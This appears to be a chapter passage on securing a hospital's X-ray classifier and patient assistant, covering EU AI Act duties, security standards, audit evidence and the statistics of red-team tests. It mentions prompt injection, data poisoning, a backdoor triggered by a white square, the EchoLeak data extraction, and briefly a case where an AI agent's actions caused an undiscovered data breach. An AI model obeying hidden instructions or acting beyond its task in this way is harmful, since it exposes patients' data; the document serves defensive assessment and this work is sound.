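Advocates of openness and of secrecy can both overstate their case. Published weights do not disclose the training data, and scanners miss many backdoors, so inspection offers limited assurance. A hospital that runs its own model but neglects security updates may expose more data than one that uses a careful supplier. Keeping weights secret is a weak defence for an ordinary model, because attacks prepared on one model often work on another. The case for withholding weights is strongest where a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a mistaken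 release could not be undone. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them, because it lacked the evidence to justify restrictions. Models have become much more capable since then, so the advice is a poor guide to the most powerful ones.

An open model is a reasonable choice for the hospital's assistant if the hospital has staff who can run it securely. The limits on the assistant's tools work equally well whether or not an attacker has the weights. The hospital should not publish the classifier's weights, because anyone could then test whether a particular patient was in the training data. It can let outside researchers examine the classifier on site instead.

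### What proportionality requires

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines accept that no fixed formula resolves such tensions. They ask practitioners to identify the values in conflict, assess the risk each option poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. Whoever makes the decision must answer for it and keep reviewing it. The guidelines exclude some rights, such as human dignity, from any balancing. If no acceptable compromise exists, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form.

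They also call for proportionality, which means that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires. Where several measures would work, an organisation should prefer the one that does least harm to people's rights. Having staff read every message to the assistant would be disproportionate if alerts about the assistant's actions caught the same attacks. Even a necessary measure can be disproportionate if it does more harm than it prevents.

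### How common an attack would have to be

Suppose the hospital, which X-rays 2,000 patients with pneumonia each year, is choosing between its ordinary classifier and a hardened one. The numbers in this example are invented. On unaltered images, the ordinary classifier misses 6% of pneumonias and the hardened one misses 9%. On images that an attacker has altered, the ordinary classifier misses every pneumonia and the hardened one misses 30%.

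Let a be the additional share of pneumonias that the hardened classifier misses on unaltered images (0.03), and b the share it saves on altered ones (0.70). The two classifiers miss equally many when the share of altered images is

q = a / (a + b) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 4.1%

| Altered pneumonia images per year | Missed by the ordinary classifier | Missed by the hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 180 |
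| 20 (1%) | 139 | 184 |
| 82 (4.1%) | 197 | 197 |
| 200 (10%) | 308 | 222 |

The hardened classifier is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 82 of the 2,000 images. That threshold would fall to 14 images a year if hardening added only half a percentage point to the ordinary miss rate, and rise to 250 if it added ten points. The hospital can measure the loss of accuracy on its own X-rays, but it can only guess how often attackers will strike.

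The harm from a missed pneumonia does not affect the threshold as long as that harm is the same for altered and unaltered images. If attackers picked patients for whom a miss would do ten times as much harm, the hospital would have to multiply b by ten, and the threshold would fall to about nine images a year.

The hospital can also stop the attack in less harmful ways, by hashing its own images and giving images from other clinics a fixed place in the queue. Suppose these measures cut the share of altered images that reach the classifier from 5% to 0.1%. Hardening, which would be worthwhile without them, would then cause about 59 more missed pneumonias a year than it prevented, so it would be disproportionate.

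The hospital should therefore keep the ordinary classifier, and a named manager should record the figures and the reasons. Because radiologists read every image, a miss means a delay of up to four hours, but patients' representatives should still see the comparison. The manager should reopen the decision if staff confirm, say, ten altered images in a year. That threshold is far below 82 because some alterations will go unnoticed. The manager should also reopen the decision if an insurer asks to use the classifier's output as proof of illness.

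## Showing that the requirement has been met

The hospital has chosen its protections and written down its reasons, but patients and regulators need evidence that the protections work. When the requirement existed only in ethics guidelines, nobody could use them to make the hospital provide that evidence.

### How a guideline became law

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, asked whether AI ethics guidelines affect what developers do and answered, "No, most often not." A company that ignores a guideline may damage its reputation or lose membership of a professional body, but he considered both penalties weak. He also argued that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that specific laws are unnecessary. Only two of the 21 guidelines he compared contained genuinely technical explanations, so even developers who wanted to comply would have had little technical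 guidance.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, builds on the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group and makes resistance to attack a legal duty for some AI systems. Authorities will be able to fine a large company that breaks its duties for such systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hagendorff noted that values such as robustness and safety are among the easiest to express mathematically. This helps explain why security became a legal duty, since legislators can more easily demand something that engineers know how to test.

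### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices as well as systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. These systems need an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They also have to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, names the AI-specific problems that a provider must address where appropriate:

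- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Nolte and colleagues note that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine-learning research, and suggest reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific weakness. The general wording covers a stranger whose hidden instructions change what an assistant does, although prompt injection is not on the list. It fits a curious employee less well, because the paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties". For that case, the hospital has to consult data protection law.

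Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers. The Act also accepts that some risk will remain after a provider has taken suitable measures. Surprisingly, Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Several of the thefts described earlier began with a missing password or a deceived employee, which a technical solution may not prevent.

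The legal meaning of "robustness" has also changed. The 2019 guidelines put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a European Commission policy paper of 2020 still listed it under "robustness and accuracy". Nolte and colleagues found that the Commission first moved it to "cybersecurity" in its 2021 draft of the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not strictly binding, still uses the old meaning. Researchers call resistance to doctored images "adversarial robustness". If a supplier offers the hospital a "robustness report", the hospital should ask whether anyone tested the system by attacking it, because the report might cover only blurred images and new scanners.

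The duty applies to the whole system, but Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as also requiring an assessment of each component. For the hospital's classifier, that would mean separate evidence on the X-ray archive, the published image model the classifier was built from, the finished model and the software that prepares images.

### Which rules apply to the hospital

The classifier would ordinarily count as high-risk, because software that helps doctors diagnose illness is a medical device, and most such devices need an assessment by an outside body. An organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the "provider", so the hospital would have the provider's duties. However, EU medical-device law relaxes some rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own use, and this may take the classifier out of the high-risk category. The hospital should get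 a written legal opinion before treating the classifier as not high-risk.

The assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions and books appointments. If it began deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it would fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

Its language model is subject to separate rules. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must attack its own model in tests, document the results and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, model theft and ways around a model's safety measures. Nolte and colleagues considered whether "adequate" protection is weaker than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The French, German, Spanish and Italian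 versions each use a single word for both, which suggests the legislators intended no difference.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025. Models below the systemic-risk threshold are normally exempt, so the hospital should ask its supplier whether the assistant's model falls below it. Even full compliance with Article 55 would not make the assistant secure. EchoLeak extracted data through the software around the model, and the hospital is responsible for much of that software in its own assistant.

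### The new deadlines

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems built into products. The European Parliament passed an amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

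The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products or regulated as products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites as reasons the delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Hagendorff's objection therefore still partly holds, because the EU has turned the guideline into law but no authority can yet enforce that part of it for high-risk systems.

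If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to put off a major security redesign, contrary to the law's purpose. A hospital that buys a classifier in 2029 should ask when the supplier first sold that model and, if the law does not impose the requirements of Article 15, write them into the contract.

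The amendment also allows the European Commission to relax requirements for a product if another EU law already gives equal protection. Under the Act, the only stand-alone high-risk systems that may need to be assessed by an outside body are biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces. Providers of the others will assess their own systems, though the authorities can check them later.

### Where the technical standards stand

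The EU leaves the details of Article 15, such as how many attacks a system must withstand, to technical standards. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, the authorities presume that the provider has met the legal requirement the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to provide a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). The European Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the AI Act standards by April 2025, but this draft is dated May 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that national members could comment until 30 July. CEN and CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Commission then has to review the text and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European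 Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption takes effect only when that reference is published, so no provider can yet use the standard to claim it.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) also shortened their procedure by allowing a draft with a positive result at the comment stage to skip the formal vote. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. The bodies might therefore publish a standard with a gap in its security tests even after a critic had pointed it out. They call the change exceptional and temporary.

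CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) sets out steps for the provider much like the hospital's. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies weaknesses and threats, judges the risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents everything. The tests cover poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality, and include red-team attacks. The draft is more up to date than the wording of Article 15 because it defines indirect prompt injection and has a separate clause on generative models.

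Two of the draft's principles limit what compliance would prove. First, the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Second, a provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documents. This flexibility is sensible, since some defences that suit an X-ray classifier do not work for a language model, but an assessor will have to read the justifications closely.

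The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity. To draw the line, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the AI model replaced with rules written by people. A weakness that would then disappear is specific to AI. A backdoor that responds to a white square would disappear with the model, but a test account with the password "123456" would not. The hospital could therefore follow prEN 18282 perfectly and still lose every record through a stolen login, so it also needs evidence under an ordinary security standard.

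The hospital can already use a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which ETSI, another European standards body, adopted in December 2025. It contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal, and specifies who is responsible for each. The hospital is a "developer", a "system operator" and a "data custodian" for its classifier. Following this standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

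A third document, ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, came out on 14 October 2026. It describes AI-specific threats and ways to detect and reduce them, for organisations of any size. The hospital could use it to check its threat model for omissions. Because the document gives guidance and not requirements, a supplier's claim of "ISO 27090 compliance" does not mean that the supplier has passed a test.

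The United Kingdom published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that ETSI built its standard on this code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. A British hospital that follows the code will therefore have much of the evidence that ETSI's standard requires.

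### From a checklist to a required level

The EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in 2020, remains a useful starting point. It asks organisations how exposed their system is to cyberattacks, and whether they have considered data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers). It also asks whether they have had someone test the system by attacking it, whether it has a security certificate, and how long they will supply security updates.

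Organisations fill in ALTAI themselves, and many of its questions invite a yes or no. A newer list from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, has a similar weakness. One of its yes-or-no items is whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness tests, so a hospital whose classifier had failed every test could truthfully answer yes.

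Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, developed an early method that avoids this problem by comparing the robustness a system needs with the robustness it has. The hospital could do the same for security. It might require its software to refuse every attempt to open a second patient's record, and allow the assistant to obey a hidden instruction in at most one of 1,000 attempts. It would then compare the test results with these targets. If it sets the targets before testing, nobody can lower them afterwards to match a disappointing result.

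### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for documents and then check whether they match what happens in the hospital.

| Evidence | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Assets, attackers, accepted risks, date of last review | Pick a recent change to the assistant and see whether the threat model covers it |
| Test reports | Version tested, testers' access, attempts, successes | Compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of those in use |
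| Access records | Who or what opened each record, and when | Pick 20 entries and ask for the reason; try the login of someone who has left |
| Incident plan | Who may shut a system down, and how to restore it | Ask the night staff to cut off the assistant's access, and time them |
| Breach notices | When each breach began, when staff found it, when they reported it | Compare the notices with security alerts and suppliers' messages |

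ETSI's standard helps here because it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It requires organisations to analyse threats, and to repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting. A threat model written before the hospital connected the assistant to the appointment system would not meet this requirement, however thorough it was.

ETSI requires system operators to test a system before they put it into use, but only recommends that the testers be independent. The hospital should treat that recommendation as a requirement, because engineers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built the defences. ETSI also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

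The rule on logs has a similar gap. Operators shall record what users and the system do, but they only "should" analyse the records, so a hospital could satisfy the requirement with a log that nobody has ever opened. To test whether the log is monitored, the assessor can ask the hospital to create a record for a fictitious patient and have someone open it without a good reason. If no alert reaches staff, the log will not help stop a theft, though it may help explain one afterwards.

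ETSI makes it mandatory for organisations to write an incident plan and test it. The test should include restoring a version of the classifier saved before a suspected poisoning. The hospital may discover that it kept the old weights but not the software needed to run them. ETSI also requires a published policy on how outsiders can report a weakness, and the assessor can send a harmless report to see how long a reply takes.

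Under EU data protection law, an organisation must tell the authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell those affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it need not report. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, though medical devices remain largely under their own reporting rules.

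The assessor should also check how long the organisation takes to discover a breach, because the 72 hours start only when it knows. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the Australian agency. An empty file of breach notices may mean only that the organisation didn't notice any breaches.

The hospital depends on its supplier for evidence about the language model's security. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and to publish hashes of the model components they hand over. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, so a supplier that reports no unresolved threats has probably not checked for them thoroughly.

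### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose an independent team sends the assistant 300 hostile messages and none succeeds. The report may give a success rate of 0%, but the true rate could be higher. With a true success rate of p, n independent attempts all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual method is to find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 300 attempts,

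p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

For large numbers of attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by n, which an assessor can work out without a calculator.

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Possible failures among 10,000 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A large public service that received 10,000 hostile messages a day could therefore have up to 100 failures a day despite its perfect test result. If the hospital receives 20 hostile messages a year, a 1% success rate would give it about an 18% chance of at least one failure that year. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what harm a failure could do. The 300 attempts are also too few to show that the hospital has met its own target of one in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success among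 the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes independent attempts. If the team took 30 attacks and reworded each of them ten times, all ten versions of an attack may fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the limit is nearly 10%. The report should therefore state how many different kinds of attack the team tried. If the engineers fix a weakness and test again, the team needs new attacks, because passing the old ones may show only that the engineers blocked those particular messages.

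Running more attempts would also not establish a limit on what a better attacker could do. The 1% result applies to attacks like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker may do much better. The assessor should ask how long the team had, what it knew about the defences, and whether it could revise its attacks after they failed.

The software limits on the assistant's tools need a different kind of evidence. The assessor should ask for the results of testing the limits without the model, and whether an engineer has reviewed the code that refuses forbidden requests. A thorough review of a small piece of ordinary code gives more confidence than sending thousands of test messages to a language model. The hospital should rely on these limits for its most serious risks, and use the statistics to assess the harm that the limits still allow.

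### How many organisations take these steps

Surveys suggest that basic checks are becoming more common. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 37% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before using them. In the 2026 edition, 64% did. These figures are self-reported and do not measure the quality of the process, so a short form completed by the purchasing department would count the same as a month of test attacks by a skilled team.

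IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* looked at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure cannot be applied to organisations in general, because it covers only about 80, all of which had already had a breach. Still, it suggests that an assessor with little time should begin with the access records.

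Independent audits tend to reveal more weaknesses than questionnaires do. In January 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government computer systems and found significant gaps in their resilience to cyberattacks. The government also did not know how vulnerable at least 228 of its older systems were. The audit was not about AI in particular, but a hospital's AI systems depend on the same kinds of servers and logins. A government that does not know how vulnerable its older systems are will have difficulty proving that a new AI assistant connected to them is secure.

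### What outside evaluators may see

The quality of an audit depends on the auditors' access. Besides the black-box and white-box access that attackers may have, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with only black-box access could spend weeks looking for a weakness that the developer had already recorded.

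The developers of leading models decide most of this by contract. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about its development. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. They may not have removed anything, but a reader cannot tell from the report alone. Contracts differ and change often, so the hospital should ask about the terms behind each report it receives.

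*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a scale of assurance for audits of AI companies, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The scale would help buyers because companies can currently advertise either a two-week test through the public interface or a long internal investigation as an "independent audit".

Regulators can demand more than customers can. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models since August 2026. The hospital has no such powers over its supplier and will have to negotiate. It should ask for the evaluators' full report under a confidentiality agreement, with a statement of what they could examine, who paid them and who could change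 the report. It should also secure the right to have its own testers attack the finished assistant, because anyone who evaluated only the language model will not have seen the hospital's records, tools or software.
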